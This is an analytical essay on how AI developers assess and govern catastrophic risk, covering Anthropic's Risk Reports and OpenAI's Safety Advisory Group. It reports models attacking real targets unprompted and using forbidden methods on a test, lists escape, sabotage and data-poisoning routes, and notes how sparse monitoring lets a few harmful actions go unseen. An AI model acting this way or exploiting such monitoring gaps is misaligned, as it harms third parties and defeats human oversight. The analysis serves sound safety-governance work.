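Residual risk depends heavily on whether the safeguards share a weakness. Suppose an automated filter misses 10 per cent of attacks and a monitoring team misses 20 per cent. Out of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the filter. If the team catches these at its usual rate, it stops 80 and 20 succeed, or 2 per cent of the total. But if the attacks that fool the filter also fool the team, all 100 succeed, or 10 per cent of the total, the same as with the filter alone.

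Testing each safeguard separately cannot show which of these is true. Testers have to take the attacks that beat the filter and try them on the monitoring team. Even then, real attackers may do better than the average red-teamer, because they can repeat whatever worked.

Dependence between the safeguards matters far more than dependence between the three risk areas. It can raise the share of successful attacks from 2 to 10 per cent, whereas dependence between the risk areas could change the total risk from 3 to 6 per cent at most. A reviewer with limited time would do better to look for weaknesses that the safeguards share than to work out how the risk areas are correlated.

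Anthropic had a shared failure of this kind. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) reports that traffic from the company's human-feedback vendors ran without its blocking filters for biology from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had some 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, so no suspicious exchange reached a reviewer. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. It also argued that anyone building a weapon would need the model's help repeatedly over weeks.

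Anthropic had rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as "very low" in February 2026. When it discovered the gap, it retrospectively raised that rating to "low". The models' abilities were the same as before, and only the evidence about the safeguards had changed.

### Risk compared with what rivals already pose

SAG's fourth input concerns marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that from other developers' models. If a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, an attacker can use that one, so strict safeguards on a new model prevent less harm.

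OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements in that situation, but only after rigorously confirming that the situation has arisen. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other models already pose, is valid for one company but dangerous when every company does it. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. Withdrawing any one model would barely reduce the danger, so each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero, even if the five models together create a large risk. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than a rival's limits how far standards can fall, but it also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's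 standards.

Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy in 2026 was what it calls a collective action problem. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is limited.

### The contents of an Anthropic Risk Report

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, specifies what a Risk Report must contain. Anthropic must first explain how it chose the threats to assess, which must include at least known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It must then give the evidence on each model's abilities and behaviour, and describe the safeguards and how well they work.

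Anthropic first assesses each threat separately, including the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It must also discuss whether it believes a model has crossed the relevant capability threshold and, where relevant, whether the safeguards meet the standard it recommends for the industry. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy describes the assessment of each threat in some detail, but for overall risk it requires only that Anthropic provide an assessment. It specifies no method for combining the threats and no scale for weighing risks against benefits.

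If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, the report must contain a further analysis. The company must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

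Each report must also cover changes since the previous one, including any safeguards that did not work as described. Earlier verdicts can therefore be corrected, as happened with the February rating on biology. GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic thezvi calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle.

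### How Anthropic arrived at "low" in August 2026

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to rud.is, the company rated all four threats as low, including misalignment, which it had rated "very low" in February. The rating for automated research stayed the same, but Anthropic was less sure of it because its best task-based tests had become too easy. It also acknowledged substantial uncertainty about new biological and chemical weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company's position was that the risk of the most serious harms was still low, but higher than before.

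The four ratings come from different kinds of evidence. For automated research, Anthropic relied partly on a set of problems that its researchers had already solved. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's strongest internal model, Model 2, diagnosed 62.8 per cent of them, while Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would diagnose about 85 per cent. No single test could measure misalignment in this way, so Anthropic built an argument from eight claims.

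Anthropic first defined the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour with safeguards in place. It listed eight routes to such harm, including a model sabotaging safety research, copying itself outside the company or poisoning the training data of later models. It then split the risk by three kinds of misalignment and treated the risk from each as the product of three factors: how likely that misalignment is, how much harm it would cause, and what share of the harm Anthropic would fail to prevent. The table gives the company's judgements as thezvi reports them.

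| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would Anthropic prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in a wide range of situations | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | Low expected harm, with less confidence | Likely |

These judgements account for five of the eight claims, since one claim covers the prevention of two kinds of misalignment. The other three concern the assumptions behind the table. Anthropic claims that its models probably have no strong ability to hide what they are doing, that its list of eight routes is sufficient, and that the risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

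The reasoning is structured like a calculation, but "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" seem compatible with numbers that give very different results. If severe, widespread misalignment has a 1 per cent chance of existing and Anthropic would prevent 60 per cent of the harm, the expected harm is 0.4 per cent of the possible harm. If the chance is 5 per cent and the company would prevent half the harm, the result is 2.5 per cent, more than six times as much.

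Much of the argument also depends on Anthropic's belief that its models lack strong hidden abilities, meaning that they are bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and at disguising their actions. If this is true, Anthropic's failure to find severe misalignment is good evidence that there is little of it. But Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one did. As with the filter and the monitoring team, many separate reassurances share one possible fault. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong hidden abilities might recognise.

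The claims about prevention rely partly on catching a model that misbehaves repeatedly. Anthropic monitors some of its internal traffic very lightly, and rud.is reports that the cyber incidents occurred in traffic where the monitor reads only 0.2 per cent. If the sampling is random and a model takes 100 harmful actions there, there is an 18 per cent chance that the monitor reads at least one. The chance reaches 50 per cent only after about 350 actions. A second stage filters out false alarms, but thezvi notes that in two cases it also removed most of the real ones. Repetition therefore makes detection more likely, but a harm that needs only a few actions could easily escape this part of the monitoring.

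thezvi makes a more basic objection to the second row of the table. If misalignment is both widespread and unknown, Anthropic has by definition failed to detect it, so it is hard to see why the company would be likely to prevent the harm. Anthropic claims only that prevention is "somewhat likely", and the row depends mainly on such misalignment being very unlikely in the first place.

Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low" for misalignment risk, but it chose "low". The main reason, according to rud.is, was a test of cyber abilities by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without their normal safeguards. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on its own initiative. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts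 when it wrote its report. In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it had raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because of "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures".

Raising the rating was sensible because the incidents cast doubt on assumptions that the eight claims share. But the incidents came from cybersecurity, which is not among the four threats and has no rating of its own. The overall judgement therefore includes cyber risk only where it affects one of the four threats.

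thezvi also found an inconsistency in the reasoning. Anthropic rated the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. The risk of misalignment as a whole was therefore at least "low" on Anthropic's own terms, even before it considered the incidents.

### Safety cases

Anthropic's eight claims amount to a safety case. In a safety case, the developer starts with a main claim, for example that a model will not cause severe harm when employees use it, and divides it into narrower claims. These might be that the model cannot leave its sandbox, and that monitoring would stop it in time if it did. Reviewers can then check whether the evidence supports each narrower claim and whether those claims together are enough to establish the main claim. Missing evidence counts against the model, as it does under a "cannot rule out" standard.

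Anthropic began writing arguments about misalignment risk because it could no longer be sure whether its models had crossed a threshold for AI research. Its previous policy required such an argument once a model crossed one of these thresholds. As a trial, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by summer 2025. From Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model, whether or not it had crossed the threshold. Uncertainty about the threshold then mattered less, because the company would have to defend its safeguards either way.

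In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halting further development of a model with Critical abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it did not yet say what those safeguards would be. Its September 2026 proposal to require safety cases before frontier training runs continue addresses this gap.

A safety case for training is harder to write than one for a release, because the model will change after reviewers approve the case. Anthropic already has a similar problem when it reviews models before employees start using them. thezvi reports that these reviews are much shorter than those for a Risk Report and rely mostly or entirely on tests of earlier snapshots. A developer that wants to continue a training run would therefore have to argue about abilities the model doesn't have yet, or set points at which it will stop and update the case.

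A well-organised argument can also be wrong because it leaves something out. Anthropic claims, for example, that its eight routes are sufficient. thezvi objects that ruling out those eight reveals little about an unforeseen route, because Anthropic wrote its answers with the eight in mind. The objection applies to any safety case, since its writers can only respond to dangers they have thought of, but a written case does let readers see which dangers they considered.

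### Estimating risk from the steps of an attack

Some risk analysts try to replace verbal ratings with numbers. They divide an attack into steps and ask experts how likely an attacker is to complete each one after completing the previous steps. Evaluation results help the experts estimate how much a model would change those chances. Multiplying the estimates gives the chance that an attempt succeeds. The example below uses invented figures to show the usual calculation.

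| Step | Chance without the model | Chance with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Form a workable plan | 20% | 40% |
| Obtain the materials | 20% | 30% |
| Produce the weapon | 10% | 20% |
| Use it effectively | 50% | 50% |
| Complete all four | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The model makes success six times as likely, although it at most doubles the chance of success at any one step. The calculation also lets reviewers compare safeguards. Stopping the model from helping with production would halve the overall chance of success, from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, while stopping its help with materials would reduce it only to 0.8 per cent. A verbal rating would probably be "low" with either safeguard or with neither, so it would not help the company choose between these options.

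Small uncertainties about each step compound into a large uncertainty about the result. Suppose the experts could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction at each of the four steps. The true chance of success would be 19 per cent if they were too optimistic about all four, and 0.08 per cent if they were too pessimistic. Unrelated errors would partly cancel out, giving a reasonable range of about 0.3 to 5 per cent. But experts who overestimate an attacker's skill at one step may well do so at the others. The yearly risk would also depend on the number of attempts, which is unknown.

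### Verbal ratings and their critics

The best argument for verbal ratings is that the numbers would look more precise than they are. If the plausible range in the example is 0.3 to 5 per cent, a headline figure of 1.2 per cent would mislead anyone who saw it without the range. For some threats, experts may be unable to give even a range. For example, thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" for the dangers of automated research.

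The argument against verbal ratings is that outsiders cannot check them. After reading the evidence for "low", thezvi leans towards "medium", but notes that Anthropic seems to have no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium". Neither can show that the other is wrong, because they may agree about the risk and disagree only about what to call it.

Verbal risk ratings are also hard to compare over time. In October 2025 Bowman and colleagues found the risk of misaligned action to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 called it "very low but not negligible", and a reader can't tell whether dropping "fully" meant anything. On 24 July Anthropic used its "very low" rating for Claude Fable 5 as the baseline for judging Claude Opus 5. Three weeks later it raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low", and nobody outside the company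 could tell whether its estimate had doubled or increased tenfold.

Labs cannot add up verbal ratings such as "low" either. Many people would call a risk low whether it was 0.1 per cent or 2 per cent a year. Four independent risks of 0.1 per cent make a total of 0.4 per cent a year, while four of 2 per cent make 7.8 per cent, which the same people might not accept.

If labs published numbers, readers could check the reasoning, such as whether the parts add up to the total and how far a new incident moved the estimate. The forecasts would still be hard to verify, because catastrophes are rare. If the true risk is 1 per cent a year, there is a 95 per cent chance that no catastrophe happens in five years. If it is 3 per cent, the chance is still 86 per cent, so five years without a catastrophe would hardly distinguish the two.

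Labs could get much of this benefit without claiming to know an exact figure. Anthropic could define "low" as a range of yearly probabilities, even a wide one, so that readers would know what a change of rating meant. It could also predict outcomes frequent enough to measure, such as the share of planted test incidents its monitors will catch. If those predictions were badly wrong, readers would have good reason to doubt the verdict on catastrophic risk, which depends on the same monitors.

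## Who reviews the judgement and who decides

A rating such as "low" has no effect until someone with authority acts on it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide together. The two companies differ more in who advises these executives, who is told about the decision afterwards and who can change the rules. The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework with the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026.

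| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the case? | Staff (the framework names no team) | In-house experts on each subject |
| Who reviews it? | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Employees, and usually trusted outsiders |
| Who picks the reviewers? | The chief executive or a delegate | Not specified |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the RSO |
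| Who oversees the decision? | A board committee, which can ask for reports | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which receive the report and the decision |
| Who can reverse it? | The board | Not specified, but the board and the trust must consent beforehand in some cases |
| Who approves changes to the rules? | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by SAG | The board, in consultation with the trust |
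| What may employees see? | A summary, on request | The full report for at least 200 people, and a lightly redacted one for all staff with regular clearance |

At both companies, the people who review the evidence can advise against a release but cannot stop it. Their influence therefore depends largely on how freely they can speak and whether anyone above the chief executive hears their advice.

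### OpenAI's advisory group

SAG consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and the leadership can reappoint them. OpenAI presents these renewable terms as a way to combine experience with fresh perspectives. The leadership could also use them to drop a member who often objects, by not reappointing that person, though there is no public evidence that it has.

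The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI expects the role to rotate. The framework doesn't set the group's size or mention a vote, so a recommendation could reach the chief executive even if most members disagreed with it.

SAG has more control over the earlier stages of the process than over the release itself. It approves the threat models that testers design their evaluations around, and it can ask outside specialists for an independent opinion on the evidence. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. A mistake in that decision may be harder to correct than a bad recommendation, because a model that SAG considers outside the framework never gets a Capabilities Report that others could dispute.

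The chief executive has most of the power at the end of the process. The chief executive appoints SAG's members, receives their advice, decides whether to follow it and may decide without them. OpenAI says it included the power to decide without SAG so that the group cannot "filibuster" a decision by refusing to finish its review. In the framework, OpenAI also asks SAG to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. That is reasonable advice for a group whose requests can delay a whole company, but it only pushes SAG towards less disruption, and SAG has no matching power to delay a release when it thinks the evidence is too thin.

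The main check on the chief executive is the board. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This is a stronger power than any SAG has, but the committee can use it only if it knows there is something to review. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes", but not an alert whenever the leadership overrules SAG or acts without it.

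The board's power to reverse a decision is also more useful for some releases than for others. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although some harm may already have happened. Once it has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them, so the board would have to step in before the release.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

SAG judges evidence that other people produce. In an update on its voluntary commitments before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that a Preparedness team identified, forecast and measured dangerous capabilities, and that SAG assessed the level of risk, the measures against it and the thresholds.

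In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI reportedly called the change streamlining ahead of its stock market listing.

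OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. It said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected its own story and said that, as it understood, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW added the denial to its article but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and that nobody disputed that biology and cybersecurity had been assigned to senior staff in existing teams.

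The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggest, since both describe specialists who each lead one area. They differ on whether these specialists still form a team. This matters because hacking ability can also weaken the safeguards against biological misuse, and neither the biology lead nor the cyber lead would necessarily notice. If the leads work in separate teams, Jain and SAG are most likely to combine the findings.

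The team's leadership was already unstable before the dispute. TNW reports that Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February and led the team for about five months before moving to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety, left in July, when OpenAI moved its safety work back into its research organisation. New leaders can run a good process, but they are less likely to know why their predecessors distrusted a particular test or what a product team promised a year ago.

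TNW goes too far in arguing that a named team used to "own" the decision about a critical threshold. Under the framework, the team supplied evidence, SAG made a recommendation and the leadership decided. Breaking up the team would have weakened the evidence and made it harder to see who had prepared it, but the leadership would still have had the authority to decide. TNW also points out that OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, in early August, after the reported break-up, so someone at the company could evidently still get a model held back.

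### Rules under revision

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds in the existing framework, which mostly dates back to 2023. OpenAI stressed that its new safety measures were part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

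In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. By the time it announced the rewrite, it had already said that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. The framework had not specified safeguards for Critical models, so OpenAI's leaders had to decide which safeguards would be adequate when they already had a model that might need them. People under that kind of pressure may set a lower standard than they would have a year earlier, although they also know much more about the model.

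The procedure for changing the framework gives the chief executive even more power. SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the same process as any other decision. The chief executive, whom the rules are supposed to constrain, can therefore approve new rules unless the board intervenes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes, but the board must approve them after consulting the trust. Anthropic's policy has not been stable, but people outside management had to agree to each change made under the current procedure.

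OpenAI wrote in August that the new framework would combine its safeguards across training and deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organisations as the approach developed. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety reviews before internal use and again before release. These reviews assess whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. They cover more internal models than the April 2025 framework did.

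The effect of these reviews on SAG's role is less clear. Under the April 2025 framework, SAG reviews the reports for every deployment it covers. In November OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the board committee. SAG may still examine every major release and see only some of the additional reviews, or its involvement may have become optional in general. If it is now optional, whoever carries out the stage reviews could decide which cases SAG sees, and OpenAI would have given up one of the clearest commitments in its framework.

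Some decisions cannot wait for any of these bodies. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for the training and testing of its most capable models with tools. Automated monitors look for signs that a model is stealing data, gaining unauthorised access or trying to defeat its safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

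This rule gives ordinary staff the authority to stop a model without first persuading an executive, and it makes stopping the default when they are unsure. A pause can still come too late, because an hour may pass between the first detection and the decision, and a fast model can do a lot in that time. But the rule settles in advance who must act and how soon.

### Anthropic's two approvals

Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. The company then asks other employees to comment on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the experts may revise the report in response. The comments also go to the chief executive and the RSO, and afterwards to the board and the trust. Sharing them is one of the better features of Anthropic's procedure, because the people who decide can see objections that the experts ignored, and the board can compare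 the report with the comments.

The policy gives less detail about who these critics are. It sets no minimum number and doesn't specify who chooses them. It also doesn't require the authors to answer each comment. If the authors invited only colleagues who had worked on the tests, the board would receive feedback that looked thorough but rested on the authors' own assumptions.

The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. Requiring both approvals protects against one person's mistake. If each executive would wrongly approve a dangerous model one time in five, and their errors were independent, both would approve it only one time in 25. But they read the same report, so both would probably miss a danger that isn't in it. The second approval mainly helps when the report contains the evidence and one executive gives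 it too little weight.

The value of the second approval also depends on the RSO's independence. Anthropic describes the RSO as a designated member of staff but does not specify who appoints or can remove them. An RSO whom the chief executive could dismiss would find it harder to refuse approval. The policy also does not explain what happens if the RSO and chief executive disagree, though its requirement that both approve the report suggests that either could hold it up.

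The RSO also proposes changes to the policy, oversees its implementation, checks major contracts against it and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The same person therefore helps to write the rules, interprets them and approves decisions under them. This can work well if the officer is careful and well informed, because few others will understand the policy as thoroughly, but a convenient interpretation would meet little resistance.

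Anthropic normally tells the board and the trust about a Risk Report only after the two executives have approved it. But if an argument from marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead, both bodies must approve the report too. Whether the argument played a major role is a question of interpretation, and the policy leaves such questions to the RSO. The executives could therefore end up deciding whether their own decision needs approval from the board and the trust.

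The board could question that judgement better than an outsider could, because it receives the full report and the internal comments. But it receives them only after the executives have made their decision. A rule that sent every report to the board before approval would solve this, although directors would have to review several hundred pages of technical argument in time for the company to act on their review.

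The trust is the most independent body in either company's process. SAG's members work for the person they advise and need that person's approval to stay in the group. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it gave the trustees no financial stake in the company, let them elect their own successors, and gave them the power to choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. But the trustees depend on Anthropic for information, and under the policy they have a direct say in a Risk Report only when marginal risk is central.

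Anthropic strengthened the trust's position in April 2026 by formally requiring the company to brief it regularly on training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses, and by giving it a role in outside review. The briefings let the trustees ask about a model before its Risk Report is finished.

They matter even more for models released between Risk Reports. Anthropic published those reports in February and August 2026, but it released new models in June, July and September. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model, often in the system card. The steps described above, from internal comments to notifying the board and the trust, apply to Risk Reports. Anthropic's policy sets no equivalent steps for these shorter analyses, though the RSO must approve relevant deployment decisions.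 A release that raises new questions could therefore get a lighter review than a periodic report about models already in use.

Anthropic partly makes up for this afterwards. If it starts using a powerful new model internally between reports, it must explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what has happened since. This review can improve later decisions and may embarrass an executive who was careless, but it comes too late to prevent the original mistake.

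Under Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, the board approved the evaluations in advance. Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical. The requirement had made it harder to swap a difficult test for an easier one, but keeping it would have left testers using outdated tests while they waited for the board. The company was probably right that directors are poor judges of which test is best, though they could still have approved broader rules, such as how much better a replacement test must be.

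### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind's framework is less specific about who decides. It leaves the "appropriate governance function" to judge whether a model's safety case is adequate. The February 2025 version named three bodies that might approve the company's response when a model reached a warning level: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

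Flexible wording lets a large company send different risks to different experts, and Google has the advantage that a council in the parent company can review the lab's work. But outsiders cannot learn from this wording which body has the final say, who sits on it or whether its members also run products, so they cannot tell whether Google DeepMind's reviewers are more or less independent than SAG.

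METR includes accountability among the elements that developers' safety policies have in common, by which it means internal and external oversight to encourage a company to carry out its policy. What the companies promise under that heading varies a great deal. Under the frameworks they published in 2025:

- Microsoft's executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on a recommendation to deploy.
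- Meta's decision lies with a leadership team, which can approve a model, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards.
- Amazon reviews the results of its evaluations as part of its launch process.
- xAI intends to make a named "risk owner" responsible for each main area of danger.

Microsoft and Meta identify who approves a release, at least by rank. xAI's risk owners may know their areas well, but being responsible for reducing a risk is different from being able to stop a launch. Anthropic's trust is unlike all three arrangements because its members have no stake in the company's success.

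*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which compared twelve companies' frameworks, treats governance as one of four dimensions, alongside identifying, analysing and reducing risks. It takes its criteria from risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would still have scored only 52 per cent. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding for such new policies, few of which were more than two years old. They also suggest that a company that copied its most careful competitor would still have large gaps.

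### What employees can see

Employees can notice problems that executives and directors would miss. An engineer may know that a test ran on the wrong version of a model, or that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. But the engineer can recognise that a report is wrong only if they see it.

OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendations on capabilities and safeguards, except where the information is highly sensitive. An employee could therefore find out that the leadership had released a model against SAG's advice. The summary is less useful for checking the advice itself, because it need not show how SAG weighed the evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists many kinds of evidence that a risk assessment may use, including outside research, experts' opinions, experience with released models and investigations of serious incidents.

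OpenAI employees also have to know that SAG has reviewed a model before they can ask for the summary, and someone working on an unrelated product may never hear about the review. Publishing each summary internally by default would take little extra work, since the company has to prepare one for anyone who requests it.

Anthropic gives all staff with regular clearance a Risk Report with few redactions, and gives at least 200 employees the complete version. Until July 2026, its policy was to give the complete version to all staff with regular clearance. It restricted access because some information may be both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share widely, especially as the company grows.

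A report might describe a weakness in the company's security or a way around its biology filters, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. But the most sensitive passages may also be the ones that most need checking. If Anthropic chooses the 200 readers for their knowledge, several should understand any given topic. The policy sets the number of readers but not how to choose them. Two hundred managers would satisfy it, although a smaller group that included the engineers who run the monitoring might find more mistakes.

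Timing also limits what these readers can do. Anthropic commits to sharing the final report, which the two executives have already approved. Only the employees the company consulted on the draft can influence the decision. Later readers can report a policy violation or argue that the public version leaves out too much, which may change the next report or force a correction.

### Independent reviewers or one accountable person

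One argument for independent reviewers is that they have no stake in the launch. A team that has worked on a model for a year wants to see it released, and its managers may have promised investors or customers a date. Even honest people in that position can accept a reassuring explanation too quickly. An independent reviewer is more likely to ask for another test.

Anthropic recommends to the industry that, once AI can automate research, developers should have controls strong enough to stop any insider, including the chief executive, from misusing a model to cause a catastrophe. It also argues that third parties should ultimately judge whether a developer's safety case is adequate, probably under government regulation. Yet under Anthropic's current policy, its chief executive and RSO approve the finding on whether a model has reached the research threshold.

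TNW describes the counterargument that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, and that its members may be too far from the engineering to understand a new model. In this view, specialists who work alongside the builders learn of problems earlier and can get them fixed. Many security departments have moved toward this arrangement for that reason.

This is a good argument about where to put the people who gather evidence, but a much weaker one about who should review it. A biology specialist can sit with the engineers every day and still submit the results to reviewers who have no part in the launch. OpenAI's reported arrangement would therefore be less worrying if SAG's members could not be removed for giving unwelcome advice.

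An internal audit function can add independence without creating another committee to approve releases. Banks and many other large companies have one. Its staff work for the company but report to the board, and management cannot stop their investigations. Some AI governance researchers have proposed the same for AI developers. The auditors would check whether the company keeps the commitments in its policy: whether testers used the strongest settings, whether SAG received every important result, and whether safeguards run everywhere the company says they do.

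An auditor might have caught that biology filters were missing from Anthropic's vendor traffic. Finding the gap required listing every route into the models and checking that the filters were on, not making a difficult judgement about catastrophic risk. Auditors do such checks routinely, while product teams have little reason to do them.

Anthropic has parts of such a function. It regularly reviews its own implementation of the policy, and about once a year it commissions an outside organisation to check whether it followed the main procedures. The outside review doesn't cover the substance of decisions, so it could establish that both executives approved a report but not whether they should have. An annual check may also come too late for a company that releases a new model every month or two.

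Internal auditors would also have limits. They would need enough technical skill to recognise a badly run evaluation, and people with that skill are scarce and usually work in the teams under review. They would still depend on the company for their salaries, and nothing would change if directors ignored their reports. Auditors are most useful for establishing facts, such as whether a safeguard was running, and least useful for deciding whether a remaining risk is worth taking.

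Defenders of the present arrangement reply that decisions need to be made quickly and that one person should be accountable for them. A committee can delay a decision by asking for more evidence. When something goes wrong, each member can also blame the others, which a chief executive who decides alone cannot do. OpenAI's rule against filibusters is consistent with this reasoning.

The argument from speed is strong when the decision is to stop a model. If a model is attacking another company's systems, waiting for a meeting would make no sense, which is why OpenAI's staff may pause it themselves. Releases are seldom as urgent, because delaying one costs money and may let a competitor get ahead but rarely puts anyone in danger. Exceptions include an update that repairs a broken safeguard, or a model that defenders need in order to fix software flaws before attackers find them. For emergencies,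 OpenAI's framework already has a fast track, in which SAG handles a report urgently and its chair works with the leadership on an immediate response.

OpenAI's rule lets the leadership make any decision without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whether that is to stop a release or to release a model that SAG is still examining. A narrower rule could let the leadership act alone only when it chose the more cautious option or when waiting would create a serious danger. Under that rule, the leadership could still act quickly in nearly every case where safety requires it.

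Independent review is also compatible with having one accountable person. The chief executive could keep the final decision but have to send the board written reasons before releasing a model against SAG's advice. The board could then use its power to reverse the decision in time to prevent harm. This would delay a release by a few days at most, and only when the company's own safety advisers had objected.

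## When tests or evaluators disagree

Reviewers often have to judge a model on conflicting evidence. Two tests of the same ability may give opposite results, or two reviewers may interpret the same results differently. Testers may also distrust a model that does well on the company's measures of what users like. These conflicts need different remedies. Another test can help when reviewers are unsure whether a model has a skill, but it won't resolve a disagreement about what a threshold means.

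### When tests give different answers

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its threshold for AI research. Under the policy then in force, a model reached the threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic had set a cutoff score in advance for each of a series of automated tests. If a model stayed below the cutoffs, the company could easily conclude that it hadn't reached the threshold, but a model that exceeded them needed a closer look. According to the system card, Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the cutoffs but not all. The table shows four of the results.

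| Task | Result for Opus 4.6 | Score fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 34 times faster | 4 times faster |
| Complete scaled-down research projects | 0.612 | 0.6 |
| Fix 45 difficult software bugs | 21.24 on average | More than 22.5 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language (complex part) | 65.8% | 90% |

When results conflict like this, one of the tests may be faulty. Anthropic had Claude compare the results of several models, which revealed grading failures, answers in the wrong format, and Opus 4.6's use of forbidden methods in parts of a code-optimisation test. Working under time pressure, Anthropic's staff also used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own assessment in this way, though it found no sign that Opus 4.6 had coherent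 dangerous goals.

Results can also conflict because of differences in elicitation. On a task to speed up a piece of low-level code, the model's best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's usual scaffolding and 427-fold with an experimental version. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to reach 200-fold and about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. The model therefore seemed to match less than a working day of expert work with the usual scaffolding and more than a working week with the experimental version. The higher figure is the better guide to the model's ability, because users can improve their scaffolding too. Anthropic also tested snapshots from different stages of training, some of which did better in biology and others in cybersecurity. It similarly counted the highest score that any snapshot achieved.

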